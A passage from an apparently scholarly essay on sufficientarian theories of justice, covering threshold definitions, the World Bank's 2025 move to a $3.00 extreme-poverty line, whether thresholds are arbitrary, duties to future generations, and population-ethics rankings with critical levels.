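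Vandamme observes that Shields doesn't say what should happen above the threshold, and distinguishes this silence from Frankfurt's indifference. An indifferent sufficientarian thinks that inequalities above the threshold are not unjust, while an agnostic one doesn't know, or doesn't want to say, whether they are. Vandamme regards agnosticism as legitimate but points out that it yields only a partial theory of justice, which needs another principle to complete it.

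Vandamme suspects that Shields stops there for practical reasons, because poverty is urgent and people may accept a guaranteed minimum more readily than equality. Shields denies this. He wants to know whether sufficiency principles are justified, not whether they are convenient, and notes that the most feasible policy is often to change nothing. He agrees that his view is partial but sees no problem in that, since he thinks a sufficiency principle can only be one part of a full account of justice. He believes that some principle applies above the threshold, but he doesn't specify which in the book.

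His silence is reasonable in a definition, which should cover many theories. It is a bigger problem for anyone comparing two futures in which everyone has enough, because the shift thesis then gives no ranking.

### Timmer's three claims

Timmer thinks that the positive, negative and shift theses are a poor way to define sufficientarianism, because they obscure what it shares with its rivals. He replaces them with three claims:

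- Continuum claim: at least two of the ranges that matter for justice lie on one continuum, such as amounts of money or levels of welfare.
- Priority claim: we have non-instrumental reasons to prioritise benefits in some ranges over benefits in others.
- Deficiency claim: the lower a range is on the continuum, the more priority it has.

For Frankfurt, the continuum is money, and benefits below the level of enough have priority. This priority can be lexical or weighted.

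The continuum claim distinguishes sufficientarianism from John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls puts basic liberties before equal opportunity, and equal opportunity before fairness in the distribution of resources. He therefore accepts the priority claim, but his priorities hold between different goods, while a sufficientarian sets priorities between lower and higher amounts of the same good. Timmer concludes that critics of lexical priority should object to Rawls as well.

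The deficiency claim fills a gap in the wording of the shift thesis, which requires a break at the threshold but doesn't say in which direction. If a unit weighed 10 below the line and 15 above it, there would still be a break. Something like this might happen, since Shields suggests that reaching a threshold can create new reasons. For example, political equality between fellow citizens may matter only once everyone is sufficiently autonomous. Timmer can't think of a good reason to prioritize people because they already have enough, and his definition excludes views that do so.

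It also replaces the test of the curve's shape with a test of what explains the curve. A prioritarian and a sufficientarian can both give more weight to a person at 9 than to one at 11, the prioritarian because 9 is lower than 11 and the sufficientarian because 9 is below the threshold of 10. The cubed shortfall rule therefore counts as sufficientarian if its supporters care about the range below 10 for its own sake, even though its curve has no break. The crossover at 1.4 probably doesn't count, since it is only the point where two other reasons happen to be equal.

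The drawback of this definition is that many more people count as sufficientarians. Timmer includes Temkin, because Temkin allows the urgency of great suffering to matter alongside equality. Nielsen had objected that Shields's view resembles Temkin's, and said the real dispute is about the value of equality, not about labels. Timmer agrees that the dispute is not about labels, but sees this as an advantage of the definition, because people who all accept a threshold can then argue about how much priority it gives and what rule applies on each side of it.

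### How much a gain above the line can weigh

Consider again the choice between a society with everyone at 101 and one with everyone at 10,000, where 100 is enough. Suppose that a unit below 100 weighs 20. There is a shift at 100 whether a unit above it weighs 19, 1 or 0. Moving to the richer society gives each person another 9,899 units, which are worth 188,081 per person if a unit weighs 19, 9,899 if it weighs 1, and nothing if it weighs 0. Raising one person from 0 to 100 is worth 2,000.

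All three weights are also consistent with Timmer's claims. A sufficientarian may therefore think that gains above the threshold matter little, but can't infer this from the fact that our reasons change there, or from the fact that some reasons are satiable. When people have enough autonomy to be free, one reason to benefit them no longer applies, but the strength of the remaining reasons depends on what else is valuable in their lives.

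The kind of reason that changes also matters. Shields's definition concerns reasons of distributive justice. In *How Thresholds Matter*, Axelsen and Shields (2025) distinguish the bounds of justice, which determine whether a claim is a matter of justice, from its demands, which settle conflicts between claims of justice. If 100 marks a bound, a person at 101 has no claim of justice to be at 10,000. But her life could still be enormously better at 10,000, and anyone ranking the two societies has to count that difference.

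## The World Bank's moved poverty line: is any threshold arbitrary?

In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 a day to $3.00. Its count of extremely poor people in 2022 was 713 million with the old line and 838 million with the new one. The World Bank accepts in its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) that moving a line does not change the daily lives of poor people.

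The Bank doesn't claim that a person on $3.01 a day has enough. *Further strengthening how we measure global poverty*, by three World Bank directors, calls the line "an extremely low bar". But the Bank has publicly named a figure and explained how it chose it, which sufficientarians rarely do.

### How the Bank arrived at $3.00

The Bank starts from the poverty lines that governments of poor countries set. These governments usually price a basket of food that local people eat, and add an estimate for other needs. The Bank converts the results into international dollars, which have roughly the purchasing power of US dollars in the United States. In 2025 it had lines from 23 low-income countries. The median was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00. It calls rounding to the nearest ten cents established practice, although the old line ended in a five.

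New price data account for about $0.35 of the rise. The other $0.50 came largely from governments that had raised their own poverty lines. Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* that many poor countries had improved their household surveys and then adjusted their lines to match. Suppose a family consumes $2.90 per person a day, but the old survey missed 50 cents of food eaten away from home and recorded $2.40. A better survey records $2.90, though the family eats no better. If the line stayed where it was, the family could be counted as no longer poor only because the survey had changed.

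The World Bank therefore says that the new line reflects better measurement of basic needs, not "rising ambitions". This is a good defence for countries with better surveys, but the line also applies to countries that still use older surveys. A family there with a recorded $2.60 a day would have been above a line that rose only with prices. It now counts as extremely poor, although nobody has corrected its figures.

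New data also changed the Bank's estimates of what people consume, and on their own would have lowered the poverty count. According to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025), a line raised only for inflation would stand at $2.38 and put about 540 million people in extreme poverty in 2024, roughly a fifth fewer than the Bank had previously estimated. The $3.00 line more than reversed this drop, bringing the count to 817 million, which the World Bank (2026) has since revised to 824 million. For 2022, the Bank counted 45 million fewer extremely poor people in South Asia, where India had a new survey, but 111 million more in sub-Saharan Africa.

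### Three objections to drawing a line

Critics of thresholds make three objections that are easy to confuse. One is that there is no good reason to draw the line in one place rather than slightly higher or lower. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein proposed that everyone should have the resources for meaningful agency. Arneson replied that such agency "comes in degrees" and that no unique level of it gives rise to duties of justice (quoted in Timmer). Welfare and income may be similar, in that each unit matters a little less than the one before, with no sudden drop at any point. The earliest version of the objection that Timmer cites is Goodin's, from 1987.

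Another objection is that the line is vague. Even if some people clearly have enough and others clearly don't, nobody can say exactly where having enough begins.

The last objection is that a tiny difference in welfare can't justify a large difference in moral weight. Casal finds it strange that people could "suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever" (quoted in Timmer). Arneson says more generally that a small change in the things that matter morally should not produce a large change in what we ought to do.

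A line can be open to one of these objections and not to the others. The Bank's line is exact to the cent, so it isn't vague, but there is little reason to prefer it to $2.90. Frankfurt's standard of contentment is vague, but he gives a reason for it. Whether the last objection applies depends on how we use the line. If the Bank only publishes a count of the poor, very little happens to a family whose consumption rises from $2.99 to $3.01. If an aid agency gave $500 a year to every family below the line and nothing to those above it, the same two-cent rise would cost that family the $500.

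Arneson's principle also needs some care, because a small change can tip a decision on any view. A doctor with one dose of medicine should give it to a patient who would gain 10 units rather than one who would gain 9.99. If the second patient's gain rises to 10.01, the second patient should get it. But choosing the wrong patient in either case would reduce the total benefit by only 0.01 units. Under lexical priority, whether a person is at 99.99 or 100.01 can determine whether we must forgo any number of benefits to others in order to help that person.

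So the principle is most plausible as a claim about how strong our reasons are. It then counts against lexical priority and a large jump at the threshold, but not against a kink, where the strength of our reasons doesn't drop suddenly.

### The reasons behind the proposed lines

Sufficientarians have given reasons for several different lines. The philosopher Nicole Hassoun, for example, sets the line at what a person needs for a minimally good life. According to Basili and colleagues, she offers guidance that any "reasonable, free, caring person" could use to decide where that line is.

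| Proposed line | Reason for putting it there | Difficulty in placing it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | People below it lack things that any decent life requires | Diets and other needs vary with place and custom |
| Contentment (Frankfurt) | A person above it has no active interest in more | People can become content with too little |
| The end of compassion (Crisp) | An impartial spectator would give no special weight to people above it | We must already know who is badly off |
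| Freedom from duress (Axelsen and Nielsen) | People above it face no significant pressure against succeeding in central areas of life | Pressure comes in degrees |
| A minimally good life (Hassoun) | A reasonable, free and caring person would accept it as the minimum | Such people may disagree |

These reasons help us identify what evidence would show that a line is too low. For example, a line for basic needs is too low if people living just above it are malnourished. But each reason supports a range of levels rather than a single point.

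A proposal about money has the same limitation. Researchers writing for the blog GlobalDev recommend an upper poverty line of at least $21.50 a day in 2017 prices, because extra consumption begins to matter much less at about that level. They add that $21.50 is a nice focal point because it is exactly ten times the Bank's old line. The first argument supports putting the line somewhere in that region, but the second is only a reason to choose a memorable number.

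Some reasons, such as the reason to make people free, can be satisfied completely. Such a reason could set an exact threshold, but only if it stops applying abruptly at some level.

### Is vagueness harmless?

Timmer thinks critics who object that thresholds are vague commit the continuum fallacy. Nobody can name the second at which day becomes night, but that doesn't make them the same. He suggests treating people in the grey area as if they lack enough, or asking anyone who thinks otherwise to prove it.

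This is a good answer to the objection from vagueness. It helps less with the objection about moral weight, because a priority that resembled daylight would fade gradually. Suppose a unit of welfare weighs 50 below the line and 1 above it, and the line could equally well be anywhere from 95 to 105. If we average over these possibilities, a unit weighs 50 for a person at 95, 25.5 at 100 and 1 at 105. Between 95 and 105, the weight falls by 4.9 for each unit of welfare instead of dropping by 49 all at once.

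A sufficientarian can accept this result and still give people far below the line fifty times as much weight as people far above it. But it becomes harder to say that crossing the line matters in itself, since there is no single level at which a person crosses it.

Averaging doesn't help a sufficientarian who believes in lexical priority, because on that view even a small chance that someone is below the line seems to give their claim priority. Treating everyone in the grey area as lacking enough would in practice raise the line to 105.

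### Several lines instead of one

Using several thresholds also reduces the drop. On Benbaji's view, as Basili and colleagues summarise it, people have more priority the lower the threshold they fall below, and differences between people in the same band do not matter. Suppose the thresholds are 20, 60 and 100, and a unit weighs 50 in the lowest band, 20 in the second, 5 in the third and 1 above 100. The largest drop, from 50 to 20, is 30 instead of 49.

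The idea also fits the reasons in the table. Basic needs explain why some claims are urgent, whereas contentment is meant to explain when a person's claims end. There is no reason to expect claims to stop being urgent and to end at the same level.

The drawback is that each of the three lines needs its own defence. Adding more lines would make each drop in weight smaller, but with enough of them the weights would be hard to tell apart from a prioritarian's. A sufficientarian should therefore add a threshold only where something specific changes, such as when a person is no longer at risk of starving.

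The World Bank already uses several lines, including one at $4.20 a day, typical of lower-middle-income countries, and another at $8.30, typical of upper-middle-income ones. The choice of line greatly affects how we describe the past. By the Bank's estimates, 1.5 billion people escaped extreme poverty between 1990 and 2022, but the number living on less than $8.30 a day rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.8 billion. The share of people below $8.30 still fell, because the world's population grew by much more. The 2025 update added 125 million people to the count at the lowest line but removed 180 million at the next one up.

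Someone who saw only one of these figures could think the world had made enormous progress or hardly any, depending on which one they saw. Publishing all of them makes the exact position of each line less important and lets the Bank give each line its own purpose. In *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* (August 2026), World Bank economists defend the lowest line as a way to track the people in greatest need and focus scarce resources.

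### Do rival theories have the same problem?

Timmer also replies that many critics of thresholds must set priorities too. Under Rawls's ordering, once a person's basic liberties are secure, their claims to opportunity must wait until everyone else's liberties are secure, so that person also moves from highest priority to lowest. Anyone who cares about several values must say which comes first when they conflict. Timmer thinks a theory can avoid this only if it has no threshold and either uses a single measure of value or does not compare its measures. Some forms of utilitarianism qualify, but he doubts many theories of justice do.

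He accepts that prioritarianism escapes the objection about sudden drops, but prioritarians still have to decide how quickly the weight of a benefit should fall as people become better off. If the weight is inversely proportional to welfare, a unit counts twice as much for a person at 50 as for a person at 100. If it is inversely proportional to the square of welfare, the unit counts four times as much. The idea that the worse off should come first doesn't determine which weighting is right, or whether the answer lies between them.

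Timmer's reply therefore works against the charge of arbitrariness, which applies to nearly everyone, but less well against the objection about moral weight. A prioritarian who gets the rate slightly wrong will give everyone slightly the wrong weight, whereas a sufficientarian who puts the line at 101 instead of 100 could give a person at 100.5 a weight of 50 instead of 1. Rawls's strict ordering is open to a similar complaint, but that doesn't answer the objection to sufficientarianism.

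### Choosing a line by vote

Timmer's main proposal is to stop looking for a threshold that exists independently of our decisions. He finds two ideas in Frankfurt's definition of having enough money. On the first, which Timmer calls natural sufficientarianism, people have enough when they are in fact content, so we could discover the threshold by studying them. On the second, which he calls political sufficientarianism, people have enough when it is reasonable for them to be content, so the threshold depends on what people owe one another. He holds that a threshold can belong to the best theory of justice even if its exact level is arbitrary. If a critic asks why the threshold isn't one unit lower, we can answer that a fair democratic procedure set it, provided that people can still challenge the result.

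This is how societies settle voting ages and speed limits. Officials need some number, and a fair vote gives citizens a reason to accept the result. But the vote gives no reason to think life just above the line is much better than life just below it. Timmer's answer is therefore better suited to questions about what institutions should do than to questions about which outcome is best. Timmer also assumes that the best theory of justice includes a threshold, which many critics deny.

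Basili and colleagues complain that sufficientarians have said very little about how to choose a threshold, and they treat the choice as a collective decision. They assume a finite list of goods, each with a finite number of levels that anyone can observe. Suppose the goods are health and education, each with levels from 0 to 3. A society might say that a person has enough with at least health 2 and education 1, or with at least health 1 and education 3. Neither combination matches or exceeds the other in both goods. Basili and colleagues call a set of such combinations a threshold system. Under this one, a person with health 3 and education 1 has enough, but a person with health 1 and education 2 does not.

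Their basic theorem is about rules that grade each person as having enough or not having enough. It covers any rule that would pass everyone in some situations and nobody in others. Such a rule uses a threshold system if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Isotony: if people's levels rise, nobody's grade falls.
- Separability: a person's grade depends only on their own levels.
- Symmetry: the same standard applies to everyone.

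Separability and symmetry imply that the same list of passing combinations applies to everybody. Isotony implies that if a combination is on the list, every higher combination is too. Because the number of combinations is finite, the list must have lowest members, and these are the thresholds.

None of the conditions includes a threshold, so anyone who sorts people into those who have enough and those who don't, by a common standard that ignores how others are doing, is already using a threshold system. But the theorem assumes that we should sort people into two groups, and Arneson objects that agency and similar goods come in degrees. The theorem also doesn't determine where to draw the line, since 68 different threshold systems meet all three conditions in the example with two goods.

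Basili and colleagues propose choosing among them by vote. They show that some procedures treat all voters alike, respect unanimous opinions, and give nobody a reason to misreport their view. Simple majority rule is one of these if the number of voters is odd. The result requires preferences to be single-peaked, which roughly means that each voter has a favourite standard and likes others less the further they are from it.

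The simplest case has one good. Suppose five people favour poverty lines of $2, $3, $4, $10 and $20 a day. Majority rule selects $4, because three of the five would raise any lower line and three would lower any higher one. The person who wants $20 can't raise the result by asking for $100, since the middle vote would still be $4.

The procedure guards against strategic voting but not against mistaken or selfish opinions. If most voters are well above any likely line and would have to pay for those below it, they may sincerely prefer a low one. The approach also works only for goods that others can observe, so it cannot be used for contentment or most measures of welfare.

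Basili and colleagues add that arguments about continuity have no force in their setting, because every ranking is mathematically continuous when there are finitely many levels. They are answering Cato and Chung, who prefer a rival ranking partly because it has no jump at a threshold. The mathematical point is correct, but it doesn't answer Casal or Arneson, since one step up in education could still take a person from absolute priority to none.

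### Does enough rise with wealth?

Richer countries set higher poverty lines. Our World in Data gives the figures as $1.48 a day in the Democratic Republic of Congo, $32.45 in the United Kingdom and $43.16 in Norway. These figures are adjusted for price differences between countries, so higher prices in Norway do not explain its higher line. If we applied a line of about $30 a day to the whole world, 80% of people would be poor.

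The economist Amartya Sen offered an explanation in the 1980s. He argued that a person whose income is low only relative to others' may be absolutely deprived in capability. One of his examples comes from Adam Smith, who observed that in most of Europe in his day a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. The capability to appear in public without shame is the same in both societies, but achieving it took more goods in Smith's Europe. Similarly, a child needs a computer to keep up at school once teachers set homework online.

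Sen argues that the threshold for a capability can stay fixed while the money a person needs to reach it rises. This is different from saying that people should have greater capabilities as their society becomes richer. Official lines may reflect both ideas. The World Bank denies that its lowest line rose because of higher ambitions, but says that its lines for middle-income countries partly reflect rising standards of what counts as poverty. Our World in Data welcomes such a change, arguing that the morally acceptable minimum should rise as the world grows richer.

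Sen's argument doesn't support that further step. If the standard rises only because other people have more, saying that someone lacks enough comes close to saying that they have much less than others. Frankfurt would reply that this is a concern about inequality, not need.

The difference becomes very large in a rich future. Suppose everyone's real income rises a thousandfold and the shape of the distribution stays the same. A person who now has $3 a day would have $3,000, about seventy times Norway's current poverty line. Everyone but the very poorest would easily clear any fixed line that a government uses today. But rich countries often set their lines at 60% of median income. The median would also rise a thousandfold, so the same people would still be below the line. Growth alone can never bring everyone above such a line, though a narrower distribution could.

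A line that follows Sen's argument would fall somewhere between these two. Food, medicine and schooling might become so cheap that everyone had enough of them. But the political influence that a given sum can buy depends on how much others spend. A person with $3,000 a day could be healthier and better educated than anyone alive now, and still have no real say in a society where others spend millions on politics. That person would lack something important, although the best remedy might be to limit what money can buy in politics rather than to give them more money. It would be much harder to say what they did not have enough of if they lacked only a second house like their neighbours'.

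## Leaving enough to later generations: future people and the size of the population

Suppose a country has a large but finite supply of some resource. If it depletes the supply, everyone alive today will live somewhat better. If it conserves the supply, people two centuries from now will live at a level of 150 instead of 80, where 100 is again enough. It is hard to say whom depletion wrongs, even though it seems to wrong those future people.

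### A policy that leaves nobody worse off

The choice of policy affects prices, jobs and where people live, and therefore who has children with whom, and when. After two centuries, hardly anyone who exists under one policy would have existed under the other. Clara, for example, lives at a level of 80 after depletion. Under conservation she would never have existed, and somebody else would have lived at 150.

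On the usual understanding, an action harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Depletion does not, in this sense, harm Clara or anyone else whose existence depends on it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Meyer and Roser, in *Enough for the Future*, respond with a second test. Under this test, an action also harms a person if it causes her life to fall below a level she has a right to, whatever would have happened otherwise. Clara has a right to 100 and lives at 80, so the people who depleted the resource harmed her. The usual test still applies to anyone who would exist under both policies, and an action that meets either test is harmful.

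The only way to avoid harming Clara was to choose a policy under which she would not exist, so it may seem odd that she has a right nobody could have satisfied. Meyer and Roser base the right on a general duty not to make people worse off than they ought to be. Someone who accepts that duty can blame the earlier generation without claiming that Clara could have had a better life.

The test covers only people who end up below the line. If depletion left future people at 110 instead of 80, it would harm none of them, although conservation would give other people lives at 150. Meyer and Roser accept this result. They imagine a woman with a disease who will have a slightly handicapped child if she conceives now. After three months of treatment she could have a healthy child, but it would be a different child. If the first child would be above the threshold, she does not owe it to that child to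 wait. She may have other reasons to wait, such as her own interests or other people's, and these might even amount to an obligation.

Their view also treats people at the same level differently. Suppose depletion lowers a living child's level from 150 to 110. It harms that child by the usual test, but not someone who lives at 110 a century later and would not otherwise have existed. If we think depletion is just as bad in the second case, we need a reason that doesn't depend on harm to a particular person.

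Meyer and Roser also have to say why the line should mark having enough. If it marked the average level among future people, no level would be too low as long as everyone was equally badly off. If it marked the present generation's level, a poor generation could have no duty to save so that its successors would have enough. They conclude that the line must mainly reflect how well off people are in absolute terms.

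### Why sufficiency appeals across generations

Many philosophers who reject sufficiency among contemporaries find it attractive between generations. Casal, who rejects the negative thesis within a generation, accepts that rival principles face difficulties across generations. Meyer and Roser find priority for the worse off plausible among people alive at the same time, and defend sufficiency only for our relations with later people.

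Heikkinen (2026), in *Equality and the Future*, observes that if future people will be better off than we are, their existence makes human history more unequal. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself therefore seems to have a reason against creating them. Some of the usual practical reasons for equality are also weaker between generations, because a rich person can dominate a poor neighbour but not someone who died two centuries earlier. Present people have power over future people, but making the two groups equally wealthy would not change that.

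Utilitarian and prioritarian views have trouble with large numbers of future people, because tiny gains to each can outweigh a large loss to someone alive now. Casal suggests that there could be over a billion future people for each present person. Suppose one present person could give up 100 units of welfare to bring each of a billion future people a thousandth of a unit. The total gain would be a million units. Even if a prioritarian gave these gains a thousandth of the weight of the present person's loss, they would still count for 1,000 against 100.

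Meyer and Roser avoid this by giving lexical priority to people below the threshold. A present person then never has to fall below 100 to benefit people who already have enough, however many there are. They note that a weaker view, on which priority fades to zero at the threshold, does not give this protection, because small gains above the threshold can still add up.

Lexical priority protects present people less well when future people lack enough, since we must then give up anything we have above 100 if doing so helps them even slightly. Meyer and Roser also let numbers count among people below the line, so raising a billion people from 98 to 99 could justify pushing a present person well below 100. In *Intergenerational justice and freedom from deprivation*, Timmer draws on a less demanding system with several thresholds. Reaching the lowest threshold has lexical priority only over benefits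 above the highest one, and benefits close to a threshold have weighted priority. If the thresholds were 60 and 200, people would always have to give up luxuries above 200 to help those below 60, but someone at 150 could weigh her losses against their gains.

Our ignorance of the future is another reason to aim at sufficiency. Meyer and Roser point out that we can't predict which technologies later people will have or how they will choose to live, so we can't tell how well off they will be overall. But we can be fairly sure that they will need certain basic things. *Basic Needs and Sufficiency* argues that the present generation has a duty to enable later ones to meet their needs for drinkable water, food and health care.

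This is a sensible reason for giving basic needs a central place in policy. But it concerns what we can know and does not show that a life at 300 is no better than one at 110. If we learned that a cheap policy would raise everyone in the year 2300 from 110 to 300, we could no longer appeal to our ignorance.

### Whales and dodos

Casal distinguishes two views about what follows once everyone has enough. On Conservative Sufficiency, people may use natural resources as they like provided that everyone now and in the future has enough, and there are no further requirements of equality or priority. On Conservationist Sufficiency, the best justification for damaging nature any further is gone once everyone has enough.

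Casal's example of the conservative view is Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Norwegian politician whose commission defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. Brundtland later supported whaling, and said this was consistent because enough whales would remain. Casal agrees that it was consistent, since future people can meet their needs without whales, and could even live like astronauts, on pills and without birds. Conservative Sufficiency also allows the first generation to use up whatever would have raised all later generations from 100 to 300.

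The conservationist view has maximal, minimal and moderate versions. The maximal version holds that killing the dodos in the seventeenth century was already wrong, even though wild nature was abundant, because nobody needed to kill them. The minimal version holds that such damage became wrong only with the present environmental crisis, and will stop being wrong once enough of nature is secure. A moderate version allows some damage after that point, but requires a better justification as the resource becomes scarcer. None of these versions rules out further principles of equality or priority among people.

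Casal supports conservation by appealing to the interests of animals, the value of wilderness in itself, and the interests of future people above the threshold. She argues that with a billion future people for each of us, even a weak interest in a world with whales must outweigh our desire for whale meat. This is the same arithmetic that made utilitarian and prioritarian views seem too demanding. It is less threatening here because present people would give up only what they don't need. However, the argument works only if benefits above the threshold count for something and add up across people. If they count against whaling, they should also count when we compare a future at 110 with a future at 300.

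*Why intergenerational sufficientarianism is not enough* (*Politics, Philosophy and Economics*, 2024) makes a more general criticism. It surveys the reasons for the view and formulates several precise versions of it. It concludes that no version has all the advantages supporters have claimed, and that every plausible version faces serious further problems.

A view may have some of these advantages without having them all. Lexical priority prevents the interests of people who have enough from outweighing ours, but it can require enormous sacrifices for people who don't have enough. Meyer and Roser's test of harm helps with the non-identity problem, but it can't tell us which of two futures is better if neither of the policies that lead to them harms anyone. For that we need a ranking of futures, including futures with different numbers of people.

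### Ten billion people with enough and one without

Casal notes that a duty to leave enough for future generations is incomplete without some account of how large those generations should be. If the population grows without limit, it will eventually be impossible for everyone to have enough. If it keeps shrinking, the duty becomes compatible with widespread destruction. The duty would be met even if nobody existed, since nobody would lack anything.

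The shortfall rule ranks a future with nobody in it above one in which ten billion people live at 300 and one person lives at 99, because the total shortfall is 0 in the empty future and 1 in the other. Squaring the shortfalls does not change this ranking, and neither would adding another ten billion people at 300, since the rule counts only shortfalls. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that some bounded views, on which the value of a future cannot exceed a fixed amount, also favour extinction.

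The case is less artificial than it looks, because illness and accidents will leave somebody below the line in almost any real population.

The headcount rule becomes ambiguous when the number of people can vary. In *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability*, Cato (2024) notes that minimising the number of people below the threshold and maximising the number at or above it are equivalent only when the population is fixed. Minimising the number below favours the empty future, while maximising the number at or above favours the ten billion. But the second rule also ranks a future in which eleven billion people have enough and a hundred billion do not above one in which ten billion have enough and nobody falls short.

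Perhaps a sufficientarian should not rank futures in this way. Meyer and Roser assess actions by how they affect particular, actual people, and on their view a person who never exists has no complaint. But the person at 99 has a complaint, because others brought her into existence below the line. Having no children is the only sure way to avoid harming someone like her, and the ten billion good lives give us no reason of the same kind to have children. Meyer and Roser can say that present people's interest in having children may outweigh the harm. This is reasonable, but it justifies the future by its benefit to us rather than by how good it is for the people in it.

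Another reply is that a ranking does not by itself determine what we should do. *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* makes this point about sufficientarian rankings of populations. We could think the empty future better and still have no right to bring it about. But the ranking is implausible even if nobody acts on it. Suppose everyone alive became infertile by accident and didn't mind. Under the shortfall rule, this would be an improvement, because it would prevent the one life at 99.

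Casal's own solution is a duty to leave "enough for enough others". This duty requires enough people above the threshold to preserve what makes humanity valuable and continue what it has begun. She leaves open whether extinction would be better than a future in which everyone permanently lacked enough.

This rules out the empty future by adding a value separate from anyone's having enough. It also sets a population target that we can fully meet. Once there are enough people, Casal sees general reasons against further growth while many lack enough and nature is not secure, partly because each birth risks adding someone who lacks enough. If a billion people were enough to continue humanity's projects, the duty she proposes would give us no reason to prefer ten billion people at 300 to one billion.

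### A critical level for new lives

Instead of setting a target, we could let every sufficiently good life count in a future's favour. Bossert and colleagues do this with a critical level, which is the level of lifetime welfare at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Let θ be the threshold, α the critical level and *u* a person's welfare. For each population, we calculate two totals:

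- *L* = the sum of *g*(*u*) − δ over everyone below θ
- *H* = the sum of *g*(*u*) − *g*(α) over everyone at or above θ

The function *g* converts welfare into moral value and can give extra weight to the worse off. The constant δ is high enough to make every term in *L* negative. As in their rules for a fixed population, people below the line have priority. The population with the higher *L* is better, and *H* only breaks ties.

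Suppose θ is 100, α is 150, and *g*(*u*) is *u* above the line. A person at 300 then adds 150 to *H*, and ten billion such people add 1.5 trillion. If nobody in the future is below 100, *L* is unaffected, so it is better for these people to exist than for humanity to end. (The rule applies only to populations with at least one member, but past and present people exist either way and cancel out.) Under the shortfall rule, the two outcomes would be equally good.

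However, the person at 99 reduces *L*, and *L* comes first, so the future with ten billion good lives is still worse than no future.

To rank the ten billion above nobody, we have to give up lexical priority and combine the two totals. We could, for example, count each unit above 150 as 1. For someone between 100 and 150, each unit short of 150 would count as −1, and for someone below 100, each unit short of 100 would count as −50. A person at 120 would then count as −30 and a person at 99 as −50.

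| Rule | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Shortfall rule | Nobody, one billion at 300 and ten billion at 300 are equal; ten billion at 300 plus one at 99 |
| Critical level with lexical priority | Ten billion at 300; one billion at 300; nobody; ten billion at 300 plus one at 99 |
| Critical level with a weight of 50 | Ten billion at 300; ten billion at 300 plus one at 99; one billion at 300; nobody |

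On the simple version, raising a person from 99.9 to 100 would make things worse, because someone just below 100 counts for almost nothing while someone at exactly 100 counts for −50. We can correct this problem by adding a fixed penalty of 50 for everyone below the line, which leaves the ranking in the table unchanged.

But weighing the totals means that enough good lives can make up for any amount of deprivation. With the penalty included, a billion people at 50 count as a loss of 2.55 trillion, and 17 billion people at 300 would be just enough to make up for it.

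### Where to put the critical level

Bossert and colleagues prove that the critical level can't be below the threshold if people below the threshold have lexical priority and it is always better for someone to be better off. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the critical level is 90. Adding someone at 95 to a population of one person at 50 would then be an improvement. Lexical priority would therefore imply that three people at 50, 95 and 120 are better off as a group than the same three at 50, 150 and 120, because the first group does better below the threshold. But the groups differ only in that the second person has 95 instead of 150, so the first group must be worse off if it is always better for someone to be better off.

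If the critical level equals the threshold, a person at 101 adds 1 and a person at 300 adds 200, so slightly more than two trillion people who barely have enough would make a better future than ten billion at 300. Raising the critical level to 150 prevents this, but a person at 120 then makes the future worse merely by existing, even though she has enough and is glad to be alive. A huge population at 151 could still outrank the ten billion.

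Let 0 be the level of a neutral life, which is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. Parfit's repugnant conclusion is that, however good the lives in one population are, some larger population with lives barely worth living, just above 0, would be better. Meyer and Roser note that prioritarian views that add up the value of every life imply this. A sufficientarian who gives lexical priority to people below the threshold of 100 avoids it, because everyone in the larger population has less than enough.

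But the same priority leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than people whose lives are worth living. With squared shortfalls and no fixed penalty, a person at −50 counts as a loss of 22,500, while a person at 99 counts as a loss of 1. It would then be better to add one person with a miserable life than 22,501 people who almost have enough.

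Within this family of rules, Bossert and colleagues show that we can avoid both conclusions only if the threshold is 0 and the critical level is higher. Everyone whose life is at least neutral would then have enough. This position is coherent but far from what most sufficientarians mean by enough, since someone at 5 is hardly content or free from duress. People between 0 and the critical level would also still lower the value of a future.

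A sufficientarian who wants to judge whole futures must therefore say how many people there should be and whether good lives count in a future's favour. If good lives don't count, a future in which everyone flourishes is no better than an empty one. If they count only until there are enough people, the sufficientarian must justify that number, for example by Casal's appeal to humanity's projects. If they count without limit, the sufficientarian needs a critical level.

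Sufficientarians must also decide whether better lives above the sufficiency line count for more. If every life above the line has the same fixed value, a future with ten billion people at welfare level 101 is as good as one with ten billion at 300. If a life at 300 adds more value than a life at 101, as in Bossert and colleagues' formula, then gains to people who already have enough make a future better.

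## Common-sense utopia: is a future of free and happy people close to the best possible?

If gains to people who already have enough make a future better, then a future in which everyone has plenty may still be far from the best one. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill test this with a future they call common-sense utopia. In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere if they prefer, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering the world, and bargaining has replaced war. People have restored the natural environment, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

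This future meets almost any threshold a sufficientarian has proposed. Its people are content and free from duress, and Crisp's impartial spectator would find nobody who needed compassion. (We would have to check that nobody had engineered their contentment.) Moorhouse and MacAskill still think it may have only a small fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

### A scale made of gambles

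To measure that fraction, Moorhouse and MacAskill give near-term extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. They give every other future a value between 0 and 1, or below 0, by comparing it with a gamble. A future has value *p* if a guarantee of it is as good as a chance *p* of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − *p* of extinction. A mostly-great future has a value above 0.5, so a guarantee of it is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a future above 0.9 near-best, or a "eutopia".

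In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, they report a strong intuitive preference for a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. But this preference only implies that common-sense utopia is worth more than a tenth as much as a best-case future. Someone who calls it mostly-great must also prefer it to a 50% chance of each outcome, and must do so because the guaranteed future is better, not because it would be wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

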